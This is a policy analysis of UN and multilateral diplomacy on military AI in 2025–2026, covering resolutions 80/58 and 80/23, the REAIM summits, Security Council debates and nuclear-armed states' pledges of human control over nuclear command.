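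Exchanging information would achieve less in theory, but governments could start immediately. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* builds on her speech at the talks and focuses on buying AI. She recommends that governments check suppliers, make sure they can audit a system, and arrange how to communicate about incidents. She adds five questions for officials to ask before signing a military AI contract. A ministry could use such a list without waiting for the United States or Russia to agree to anything. But it would mainly help countries that buy military AI and would do little to restrain those that build it.

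The participants did not agree on any of the proposals, but they largely agreed that they should talk again. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-jin, suggested that governments use the following months to think about what the General Assembly should do in the autumn.

### Human rights law and the companies

Joris and colleagues, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, attended the talks and criticised their narrow focus. States mostly discussed whether AI makes it easier or harder for armies to obey international humanitarian law. They often mentioned human rights law, but rarely said what it would require.

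The difference is clearest with data. Suppose an army collects the phone records of everyone in a town and uses them to train software that identifies suspected fighters. A lawyer who applies humanitarian law will mainly ask whether each attack that follows is lawful. A human rights lawyer will also ask whether the army had any legal basis for collecting the records of thousands of people nobody suspected, a question that arises even if no attack ever takes place. According to Joris and colleagues, many delegates treated such data as a neutral ingredient of military AI. On the last day, Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) made the related point that human rights law already binds states at every stage of a system's life, in peace and in war.

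The International Court of Justice supported the claim about wartime when it said in 1996, and again in 2004, that human rights law does not simply stop when a war begins. India's position in the First Committee is therefore hard to defend as a general statement of the law, although humanitarian law often decides how the two bodies of law apply to a particular attack. The critics face more difficulty politically than legally, because the paragraph on human rights law already drew the most abstentions, and India, Russia and the United States all objected to it.

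The other gap in the talks was the role of companies, which build the models, run the cloud services and maintain the software. The talks dealt almost entirely with what states must do. Joris and colleagues wanted more attention to governments' duty to regulate their suppliers, for instance through human rights conditions in contracts, and to the companies' own responsibilities.

Joris and colleagues also argue that states should stop treating military AI separately and build on the rules they have already made for civilian AI. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR made a similar argument at the talks. The principle is sensible, but governments deliberately excluded military uses from three of the texts that Joris and colleagues cite. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence, and the General Assembly's resolution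 78/265 of 2024 concerns AI outside the military domain. Governments could still copy the content of these texts into new military rules, but they would have to reverse their earlier choice, and Joris and colleagues give little reason to expect that they will.

### The summits outside the UN

The Dutch and South Korean governments have continued the REAIM summits alongside their work at the UN. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. It ended with a list of recommendations, including that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail. Only 35 of the 80 participating states signed it (Ermert 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). About 60 governments had backed the document from the Seoul summit in 2024.

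The fall in signatures is a bad sign for the summits, because the recommendations were voluntary and modest. Many observers expected A Coruña to be the last summit, but Kenya announced at the Geneva talks that it would host a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027.

REAIM has two advantages over the UN. Companies attend it, and the United States, though less enthusiastic than before, has not rejected it outright. Just Security suggests that the Nairobi summit could give developing countries better access to the people who build the technology. The disadvantage is that the hosts chose whom to invite, and they left out Russia. Russia told the Geneva meeting that a narrow group of countries was trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. Mexico, which has no dispute with the organisers, raised a milder form of this complaint in 2025, when it objected to a paragraph that described talks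 among small groups of like-minded states as inclusive.

The sponsors can reply that the summits are for trying out ideas, and that every state then gets a say in them at the UN. This reply holds as long as the ideas are still open to change by then. Several governments seem to doubt that they are, judging by the argument over the word "responsible".

### Where should states talk next?

Most states at the Geneva talks wanted a new UN process that any country could join. Many saw an open-ended working group, in which every member state may take part, as the obvious model. The General Assembly creates such a group by majority vote, and the group usually meets over several years and reports its conclusions to the Assembly. Some states wanted the group to cover military AI in general but concentrate on a few practical subjects, such as confidence-building measures or how to design systems responsibly.

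The governments that matter most to the outcome want different things:

| | Preferred forum | Attitude to a decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and South Korea | The General Assembly, step by step, with the summits alongside | Leave the endpoint open |
| United States | None at the UN | Rejects a UN role altogether |
| Russia | The Disarmament Commission | Consensus, with all the major powers present |
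| China | A new UN process | Supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons |
| India | Established multilateral bodies | Wants more convergence between states |

Russia and the United States both voted against resolution 80/58, but for almost opposite reasons. Russia is willing to discuss military AI in a forum where it can block the result. In November 2025 it argued that the Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion as the Geneva meeting at no extra cost. In June 2026 it told the Geneva meeting that the Commission could agree on practical guiding principles. But by then the United States had blocked the Commission's item on emerging technologies, citing a similar concern about sovereignty.

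Russia also accepts UN texts about AI when they don't apply to its military. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on sharing AI technology with developing countries. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the draft explicitly excludes military use, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

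China presents itself as the cooperative great power. It voted for resolution 80/58 and supports a new process, but Just Security expects it to be cautious in practice about rules that would limit its military advantages. China has not yet had to choose between cooperating and protecting those advantages, because American and Russian opposition has kept the stricter proposals from getting far.

India, which takes part in the talks on autonomous weapons, warned the Geneva meeting that parallel processes could produce competing sets of rules. It wants the smaller initiatives to support the established ones, not replace them. With competing rules, a government could follow whichever suited it better, for example if a REAIM document called for "appropriate human judgement" and a UN text called for "human control".

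### What a consensus rule would gain and cost

The sponsors of a new working group would have to choose between majority voting and consensus. UN talks on cybersecurity show what each side might gain from consensus. The First Committee approved a permanent, consensus-based UN mechanism on information technology security without a vote in November 2025, on the same day that it voted on military AI. Russia had helped to start the talks behind the mechanism, and the United States said it was "pleased" to join, although it disliked some wording on gender and development and insisted on low costs. Conference services for the mechanism would cost an estimated $467,000 in 2026, about seven times the figure for the Geneva talks on AI.

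So the United States and Russia can both accept a permanent UN forum on a technology with obvious military uses, as long as each can block the forum's decisions. Israel, which also opposed resolution 80/58, praised the cyber talks for the same reason.

A working group that needed everyone's agreement would move slowly. Iran said in its statement on the AI resolution that after some 25 years of talks on cybersecurity, states still disagreed about how international law applies. Military AI is changing much faster than that, and armies might buy a new generation of software every year or two while the group spent its first years on definitions.

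Consensus also seems unlikely to persuade the current US government to take part. Its objection to resolution 80/58 was to the UN having a role in AI at all, and Just Security describes it as almost certain to stay out of any UN process on military AI. Russia would be more likely to join, if only to block decisions it disliked. Consensus could therefore give Russia a veto without bringing in the United States. The sponsors might do better to let a group decide by majority vote on voluntary reporting, which restricts nobody's forces, and keep consensus for anything that resembles a rule.

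The First Committee had to decide in October 2026 whether to back a new forum, but the CCW's parties would not settle the future of the talks on autonomous weapons until November. If states voted for a new forum in October, it might overlap with the existing talks, but if they waited, they might lose a year.

### The decision of autumn 2026

The First Committee approved the Dutch-Korean resolution for a third year running, the South Korean government announced in early November (Korean Culture and Information Service, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026). The government labelled the announcement "structured dialogue", which sounds like more than another three days of informal talks but less than a working group. Such a format would fit the sponsors' preference for small steps and let them continue the talks without first settling the dispute over consensus.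 The label alone does not prove that states chose this format, and it does not show who may block a decision.

The full Assembly votes on the committee's texts a second time. It had begun to adopt them by 4 December, when CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported that it had adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology. The full Assembly is very unlikely to reject the military AI text, which gained a vote between the committee and the full Assembly the year before.

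On 21 November, the CCW's parties extended their talks on autonomous weapons to 2028, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. States that want a working group on military AI now know that those talks will continue, and they could define the group's subject to avoid overlap. The next regular opportunity to create the group is the First Committee's session in autumn 2027.

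### The Security Council debates

The Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023, with Britain in the chair. Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would ban lethal autonomous weapons operating without human control. He also supported a new UN body to help govern AI. China wanted regulation to keep the technology from running out of control. Russia questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI and preferred to leave it to specialists. The United States warned governments not to use AI to censor or repress people.

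The Council discussed the subject again on 19 December 2024, this time with the United States presiding. Guterres repeated his call for limits on autonomous weapons by 2026. The United States was still promoting its Political Declaration and voted for the General Assembly's resolution on military AI around the same time, so it and Guterres at least agreed that governments should discuss the subject together.

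South Korea chaired a high-level Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, with around 80 states and observers taking part. Guterres told the Council that people must always keep authority over "life-and-death decisions". Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief adviser on technology, answered that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Six weeks later, the American delegation gave the First Committee almost the same reason for voting against resolution 80/58.

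In September 2026 the United States and China took opposite sides on AI governance in the Security Council. According to CNews, the American representative opposed any global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everybody else in AI and intended to stay there.

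The United States has little reason to accept limits on military AI if it believes it is ahead. China's position also serves its own interests, since a country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader. This gives the United States an easy reason to dismiss China's proposals, whatever their merits. Britain and France have been less hostile to UN discussion. Neither voted against resolution 80/58, although both voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command. Their support cannot produce a Security Council decision while the United States is opposed, because it holds a veto.

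The Council has given Guterres a prominent place to make his requests but has not acted on them. Its debates in 2023, 2024 and 2025 all ended without a resolution. His deadline for autonomous weapons and his term of office both expire at the end of 2026, but the diplomats in Geneva have given themselves until 2028.

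## What does the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command demand, and who opposed it?

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, which demands that people keep control of the systems states use to command nuclear weapons. Only the nine nuclear-armed states can carry out this demand, and six of them voted against the resolution. Although the resolution would not ban AI from nuclear command, several governments that say humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons did not vote for it.

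### What the Assembly demanded

The official text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is less than two pages long. Nine opening paragraphs give the Assembly's reasons, and four numbered paragraphs contain its demands and decisions. The opening verb of each numbered paragraph indicates how much weight the Assembly gives it.

| Paragraph | Verb | Who should act | What they should do |
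|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demands | Nobody named | Keep nuclear command systems under human control and oversight, with or without AI |
| 2 | Urges | "Nuclear-weapon States" that have not yet done so | Publish policies that promise human control and put it into practice |
| 3 | Stresses the need | Nobody named | Develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing forums |
| 4 | Decides | The Assembly itself | Put the subject on its agenda for the session that began in autumn 2026 |

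"Demands" is about the strongest word the General Assembly uses. The Assembly used it in March 2022 when it told Russia to withdraw its troops from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw them.

The resolution's first paragraph covers every nuclear command system, whether or not it contains AI. A simple automatic switch that launched missiles when a sensor detected an explosion would breach it as clearly as a language model that ordered the launch. AI is still allowed if people keep "control and oversight", but the Assembly did not explain what either word requires. If warning software merged all the sensors' reports into one figure, the danger described earlier, a president would still control the launch, but it is doubtful that anyone would oversee the software.

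In the resolution's opening paragraphs, the Assembly expresses concern about distorted information, shorter time for decisions, automation bias and "hallucinations", which are false outputs that a model presents as fact. But the numbered paragraphs contain no corresponding requirements. They do not specify how many minutes a leader needs to decide, how many independent sensors must confirm an alarm, or what officers must be able to check.

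The Assembly also left "command, control and communications systems" undefined, although nuclear-armed states use the term differently. A government could apply the demand to its launch orders but not to its warning satellites, where AI is more likely to mislead a leader.

In the second paragraph, which is more specific, the Assembly asks governments to state publicly that any nuclear command system using AI will stay under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to "operationalize" this promise, which presumably means turning it into procedures. However, it asks them to inform others only "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security". A government could publish one sentence, keep the procedures secret, and claim to have complied.

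It is also unclear which governments this paragraph addresses. If "nuclear-weapon States" has its Non-Proliferation Treaty meaning, the Assembly did not ask India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish anything, although the first paragraph covers their weapons too.

Only the fourth paragraph was certain to take effect, because it concerned the Assembly's agenda, which the Assembly itself controls. Mexico, the main sponsor, told the First Committee that the draft would cost nothing and create no new process, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The resolution on military AI in general at least secured three days of talks.

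### Who wrote it and how it changed

Mexico submitted the draft in mid-October 2025 with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the United Nations library record, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Bolivia and Brazil were among the states that added their names. All six original sponsors belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and nuclear powers carried out tests in what are now Kazakhstan and Kiribati. Governments that rely on nuclear weapons therefore had some reason to see the draft as part of a wider campaign against those weapons, even though it concerned software.

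To support the resolution, its sponsors cited the final document of the Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, in which states agreed to consider proposals for preventing nuclear war, "where possible through international agreement". Human control of AI is a new proposal of this kind. The sponsors also took note of resolution 79/239, the Assembly's first on military AI. "Taking note" of a resolution acknowledges it without endorsing it. They also quoted promises of human control made jointly by China and the United States, and others from France and the United Kingdom.

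Mexico had begun consultations in July and weakened the draft during them. Three governments discussed the changes in speeches on 3 November, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), also an automatic transcript. Egypt regretted that the text "had to give up on a considerable portion" of its ambition on disarmament. Switzerland praised Mexico for making the text more focused and balanced, and Japan also valued the revisions.

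None of the three said which sentences Mexico had changed. The exceptions for national security and voluntary reporting look like concessions, as does a paragraph on AI's possible benefits. Egypt and Zimbabwe objected to calling the risks "possible", as the title does, because they considered them already real.

The concessions seem to have persuaded some hesitant states, since Switzerland said the changes had contributed to its decision to vote in favour. The nuclear powers that opposed the text were not persuaded, and Egypt complained that the nuclear-weapon states had chosen to turn their backs despite Mexico's genuine efforts to find common ground.

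### How states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. (The Arms Control Association dates the committee vote to 6 November, which was the day of the vote on military AI in general.)

The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi voted against the resolution in the committee. The Central African Republic joined them in December. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic have no nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by either vote. India abstained in the committee. China and Pakistan are not on the list of opponents that the United Nations published after the Assembly's vote, but the list does not show whether they supported the text or abstained. At most two of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore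 voted for the resolution in the committee.

Countries that depend on American nuclear weapons for protection, such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and Poland, did not vote against the text either. Japan abstained, and other votes on the same afternoon suggest that most of the rest did too. The figures below come from the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025).

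| Draft resolution | Submitted by | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear disarmament | Myanmar | 113 | 43 | 19 |
| Follow-up to earlier disarmament obligations | Iran | 109 | 46 | 16 |
| Faster disarmament | Egypt, for a group of states | 127 | 39 | 12 |
| AI in nuclear command | Mexico | 115 | 8 | 44 |

(Software produced this transcript, but its totals for the Japanese draft and two Egyptian drafts at the same meeting match the official record in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).)

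About 40 states, mostly nuclear powers and their allies, regularly vote against resolutions that press for disarmament. Mexico's draft had about 35 fewer votes against and almost 30 more abstentions than the average for the other three drafts, with a similar number in favour. The allies probably moved from opposition to abstention. The result was therefore better for Mexico than it looks from the 115 votes alone, because it separated the United States, France and the United Kingdom from nearly all of their allies. It is less clear whether the allies moved because of Mexico's concessions or because few governments want to be seen voting against human control of nuclear weapons.

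The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. The paragraph on AI's technical weaknesses passed by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions. The paragraph that put the subject on the following year's agenda passed by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions.

### The reasons that abstaining states gave

The Assembly's rules bar sponsors from explaining their votes, so Mexico could not answer its critics after the vote. Its replies have to come from its earlier speech and the wording it negotiated.

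Japan and India thought the text neglected the benefits of AI. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. India told the committee that AI could improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Switzerland voted in favour but wished the text had explained how AI could make nuclear war less likely.

The sponsors included a paragraph on opportunities, but it covers only AI that supports disarmament, for example by helping to verify it. It omits better early warning, probably the benefit that matters most to a state that intends to keep its weapons. The criticism has some merit, but the resolution would allow software that reduces false alarms as long as people stayed in charge, so the omission is a weak reason to withhold support from the demand itself.

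India also argued that the subject was very complex and that states lacked a common understanding of the concepts. Mexico could reply that the third paragraph calls for exactly these "common understandings". Switzerland said that the text did not address how human control of nuclear weapons differs from human control of other weapons. Its other complaint, that the text does not say concretely how the follow-up work should proceed, is harder to answer. Mexico had promised not to create a new process, which kept costs low and made the draft easier to support but left nobody in particular responsible for defining the terms.

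Switzerland abstained on the paragraph about technical weaknesses for two reasons. It argued that "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" are dangers of any computer system, not specifically of AI. That is correct, since an enemy can also break into ordinary software. It also argued that the paragraph might imply that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. This is less convincing, because the drafters described an intermediate step in which errors lead to misleading outputs and false understandings, which could then contribute to nuclear use.

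### What the opponents could object to

France delivered a joint explanation of vote for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States on 31 October. On 3 November, the American representative referred delegates to that statement for the three countries' views on "a number of other resolutions", and did not mention AI. Israel's speech the same day dealt with two other drafts. The resolution's wording suggests several objections that these and other nuclear-armed governments might have.

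They could regard their existing promises as enough. The Assembly itself took note of the statements by China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, so demanding the same thing again may seem odd. The sponsors' answer is that the second paragraph goes beyond a promise. The joint affirmation by China and the United States is a few words in a statement by two leaders, and an officer on duty would need more detailed instructions. The first paragraph also applies to nuclear-armed states that have promised nothing.

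Opponents might also object to the choice of forum. The Trump administration rejects a UN role in governing AI, and its representative told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". The United States also asked sponsors of the yearly nuclear resolutions to submit them every two or three years instead. A nuclear power might reasonably prefer to discuss its command systems with the few other states that have them. Mexico's text leaves room for this, because it sends the follow-up work to existing bodies and treaty meetings and reserves none of it for the Assembly. Opponents could still object that 193 states, most of them without nuclear weapons, should not make demands on this subject at all, and the sponsors would answer that a nuclear war would kill their citizens too.

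A more practical concern is secrecy, because a government that published exactly where people check its warning data would show an enemy whom to deceive or attack. The exception for national security lets it omit such details. The sponsors gave up a lot by including this exception, because a state can also use it to hide that it has no procedures.

Finally, the resolution ties human control to disarmament by including the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in each of its first three numbered paragraphs. Mexico told the committee that the resolution could only be understood this way. Zimbabwe explained that, without the phrase, supporters feared a demand for human control might look like permission to use nuclear weapons as long as a human decides.

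The phrase is hardly new, though a government that bases its security on nuclear deterrence may dislike it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already obliges the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom to pursue disarmament negotiations. On 3 November the American representative also spoke approvingly of the "goal of a world without nuclear weapons" in a Japanese draft, although the United States abstained on that draft because of other paragraphs. The link to disarmament can therefore hardly explain the American vote by itself. It might explain more about the votes of Israel and North Korea, which do not consider themselves bound by the treaty.

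### Can a state promise human control and vote against it?

It can, at least logically. Much depends on what the state has promised, because the resolution covers more than some of the promises it quotes.

Suppose AI manages the radio network that carries a president's launch order. When an attack damages one link, the software chooses another route within a second, without an operator's approval. China and the United States have promised human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so using this software would not break their promise. France and the United Kingdom have promised it for "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which could well include choosing the route. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems themselves. That would certainly include the radio network, but it is unclear whether an operator would have to approve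 each change.

The United States can therefore oppose the resolution and still keep its promise, because the resolution asks for more than it promised. France and the United Kingdom cannot make this argument as easily, since their own statements promise almost as much as the resolution asks for. If they stand by those statements, they are more likely to object to the link to disarmament, the forum or the precedent than to human control itself.

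A government in that position had two other ways to vote. It could have abstained, as India did. India told the committee that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons, but it abstained because it disliked other parts of the text. A government could also have requested a separate vote on the first paragraph, voted for that paragraph, and opposed the resolution as a whole. Such requests are routine, and the committee held 18 separate votes on parts of the Japanese draft that afternoon, but nobody requested one on the demand for human control.

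The missing vote makes the record hard to interpret. Opponents may have thought their position was clear enough, or preferred not to reveal whether they accepted the paragraph. The result does not show that six nuclear-armed states want machines to launch their weapons. But a promise of human control is meant to reassure an adversary in a crisis, and voting against a demand for it makes the promise a little less reassuring. The six states could have avoided this by abstaining, without any military disadvantage.

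### What the demand can achieve

The demand is not binding, but repeated resolutions can sometimes help show that states regard a rule as customary law, which binds them without a treaty. In 1996, the International Court of Justice found that the General Assembly's resolutions against the use of nuclear weapons fell short of proving such a rule, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. The votes against Resolution 80/23 are a bigger problem, because they include most of the states whose behaviour it concerns.

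The number of supporters is a poor guide to how governments will behave. A state without nuclear weapons can easily promise to keep them under human control, because the promise doesn't require it to change anything. Support from China or Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, would mean more than support from a hundred states that don't.

The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian research institute, calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry between states, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The voting record supports this judgement. The Arms Control Association is more positive, calling the two military AI resolutions of 2025 "pioneering efforts" to understand what the technology could do in war. That description fits the general resolution, which led to talks with engineers and lawyers, much better than the nuclear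 one. Egypt wanted an urgent discussion based on scientific evidence, but the Assembly did not arrange one.

The second paragraph probably has the most practical value because anyone can check whether a nuclear-armed state has published a policy on AI in nuclear command, whether the policy rules out a machine starting the decision to use nuclear weapons, and whether it explains how officers would keep control. A member of the British or French parliament could ask a minister the same three questions, though the government may refuse to answer.

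The vote also undercut the promises of human control that four of the five permanent members of the Security Council had made before October 2025. Supporters can still cite those promises, but three of the four have now voted against a text demanding such control. An informal statement by all five might have been more useful than the resolution, even if it was weaker, but there is little sign that Mexico could have got one.

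### What happened in autumn 2026

The agenda item let any state submit a new draft to the First Committee in October 2026, but did not require one. It is unclear whether Mexico or another state submitted one and, if so, how it differed from the first text and how states voted.

On 19 October India told the committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). It said something similar when it abstained a year earlier. India also repeated its call to take nuclear weapons off high alert, which it has promoted in a yearly resolution since 1998. That would address the shortage of time for decisions more directly than Mexico's text does, because leaders who cannot launch within minutes have longer to decide.

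Governments that explained their votes in 2025 made requests that Mexico would find difficult to meet in any second version. Switzerland wanted the text to be more precise about human control, the follow-up work and the benefits of AI. Iran hoped it would include Iranian proposals, and Egypt wanted Mexico to restore the ambition on disarmament that it had given up. Japan wanted to continue discussions in a "realistic and pragmatic" way. Saying more about AI's benefits might win over Japan and India, but stronger disarmament language would probably lose their support again.

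The Assembly placed the item on the agenda of only one session, the one that began in September 2026. It could keep the item on the agenda for 2027 without a new argument over human control, because it can renew an item with a short procedural decision. The First Committee did this in 2025 for a treaty on nuclear bomb material that states have still not begun to negotiate.

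## What have nuclear-armed states and the nuclear treaty conferences said about human control?

Several governments that withheld support from resolution 80/23 have promised human control of nuclear weapons elsewhere. All five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have publicly made some form of this promise. The treaty's parties tried to agree on a sentence about human control in May 2026, but the sentence was dropped from the draft. In December the parties to the Prohibition Treaty, none of which has nuclear weapons, adopted a call for human control of nuclear arsenals.

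### What the pledges promise

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the main pledges. The table compares them with what India told the First Committee in October 2026.

| Who and when | Promise | Does it reach warning and advice? | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, where an action is "critical" | Kimball still cited it in July; the United States has a newer version |
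| China and the United States, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Kimball still cited it in July; President Biden, who made it, has left office |
| United States, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Current |
| Russia, May 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Current |
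| India, October 2026 | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Current |

The differences matter most for the advice a leader receives. Suppose a warning arrives and software draws up a list of possible strikes for the president. The US–Chinese wording would allow this even if nobody checked the list, because a person still makes the decision. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a broader promise in 2022, which would require people to control how the list is produced because it helps inform the decision. But each government judges for itself which actions are "critical", and it might count an officer merely forwarding the list as "involvement".

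The United States kept most of this promise under President Trump. The wording in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference closely follows a sentence in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The older sentence applied to "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, but the new one omits those words. The omission may be only an edit for brevity, but on a strict reading, one person somewhere in the process would now be enough. Unlike the other pledges in the table, the American one explicitly covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it.

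The United States has been less consistent elsewhere. In 2023 it drafted a Political Declaration on military AI that would have committed every endorsing government to the 2022 promise, but removed that passage before publication. In 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI must not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out the president's decisions. A law is harder to abandon than a working paper, but this principle applies only after the president decides. A faulty warning model could mislead the president without breaching it.

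None of this keeps AI out of the military commands that handle nuclear weapons. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped interpret large streams of data. The American pledge allows such use as long as a person stays involved.

Russia's pledge covers the whole "field of nuclear weapons" and mentions strict oversight by the country's top leaders, but it is vague, because a "decisive" role for people leaves room for machines in many other roles. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which Russia reportedly still operates. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions while its bunker had lost contact with the General Staff, a few duty officers could order a launch. Those officers would depend heavily on the sensors, but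 their role would still be decisive, so Perimeter seems compatible with the pledge.

China's promise is the narrowest of the five. It comes from the Chinese and US governments' separate accounts of a meeting between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The leaders also spoke of developing military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner", which commits them to little.

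The European Leadership Network brought together experts from the five states for confidential discussions in 2023. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) reported that all five supported keeping "humans-in-the-loop" but that it was unclear how far they meant the same thing. The later statements have not cleared this up, but they share the minimum position that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

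India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside the NPT, so they do not submit the kind of report in which Russia and the United States restated their positions. Pakistan assigns nuclear decisions to a National Command Authority under its prime minister, but this does not determine what advice the authority may receive from software. The Times of Israel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons* explains that Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Israel could hardly describe how people control such weapons without admitting that it has them.

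North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces is close to the opposite of a pledge to keep humans in control. It gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but it also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" could mean that a machine would launch the strike or that officers would have standing orders to fire. An adversary planning a strike on the leadership cannot be sure which, and North Korea may prefer that uncertainty.

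### What rivals can achieve by declaration

A declaration by nuclear rivals has an advantage over a General Assembly resolution because the governments making it own the weapons. Two leaders can agree on it at one meeting. It can also ease fears that might lead a rival to automate. For example, if Chinese officers believed that American software could launch a retaliatory strike by itself, they might want equally fast automation. A credible American promise that it could not would remove that reason for wanting it.

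The promise's credibility depends on how the governments carry it out, and they have shared few details. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, complains that the major nuclear powers have never held sustained talks on how each puts the "human in the loop" into practice. He wants them to keep AI-assisted warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and to stop using AI to select nuclear targets. He also proposes that they report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts.

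Saltini proposed that officials of two rival states discuss the principle of human control while outside experts work out how to ensure it in practice. She also wanted the five NPT nuclear-weapon states to agree on a moratorium on high-risk AI, such as large language models, in nuclear command. The two-track talks seem the more realistic starting point, because governments could discuss procedures without first agreeing on which models are high-risk, a definition that would soon need revising.

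### Human control reaches the NPT conference

France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted the working paper containing their pledge to the previous NPT review conference, in August 2022, though Kimball describes it as a First Committee paper. The pledge remained their own statement, and the 2022 conference adopted no final document because Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

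AI came up more often at the treaty's later meetings, but in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, Alvira (2025) called the discussion "vague and overarching". She expected resistance once it turned to nuclear command, and suggested beginning with a less sensitive subject, such as how AI could help International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors.

Other participants addressed nuclear command directly. One NPT working paper, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on the nuclear-weapon states to commit jointly to human control and involvement in decisions that "could lead to" nuclear use. This wording extends to decisions made before a launch order, which could include raising the alert level or treating a radar signal as an attack. The paper also calls on those states not to interfere in each other's command systems.

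In February 2026, UNIDIR and UNODA held a briefing, *The nuclear–AI nexus*, for the coming review conference, in a series sponsored by Switzerland. When the conference opened in New York on 27 April, Guterres told delegates that humanity must never cede control over nuclear weapons (RTTNews, 2026).

### How the sentence disappeared

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft (the "zero draft") of the final document and then four revisions. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) confirms that the first draft included a call for human control that was absent from the last revision.

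An anonymous online comparison, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), gives fuller wording for the earlier texts. It is unverified, but it contains the phrases that more reliable accounts quote. The dates and details in the first three rows of the table come from it.

| Draft | On human control | On technology |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | Over "nuclear weapons at all times" | Reduce risks from emerging technologies; AI not named |
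| First revision, 13 May | Over "decisions to employ nuclear weapons"; welcomes the nuclear-weapon states' own statements | Names AI |
| Second revision, 17 May | Must be "full and effective" | Adds the benefits of technology for disarmament and non-proliferation |
| Third revision, 21 May | Nothing | "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", as a topic for discussion |
| Fourth revision, 22 May | Nothing | The same topic |

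Changing "nuclear weapons" to "decisions" probably mattered more than later adding "full and effective". For example, once Russia's planned underwater vehicle Poseidon was out of radio contact, people would have controlled the decision to use it but not the weapon itself.

Supporters of human control may have helped bring about this change. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, many states backed the zero draft's wording, and several also wanted it to require effective human control over decisions on use. Those states wanted the requirement added to the existing wording, but if the anonymous comparison is right, Viet replaced that wording with it.

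The first revision could also have been easier for the nuclear powers to accept because the conference would have welcomed their existing statements, and so asked them to stand by what they had already said. Its call for evidence-based discussions on measures to reduce the risks would have been new.

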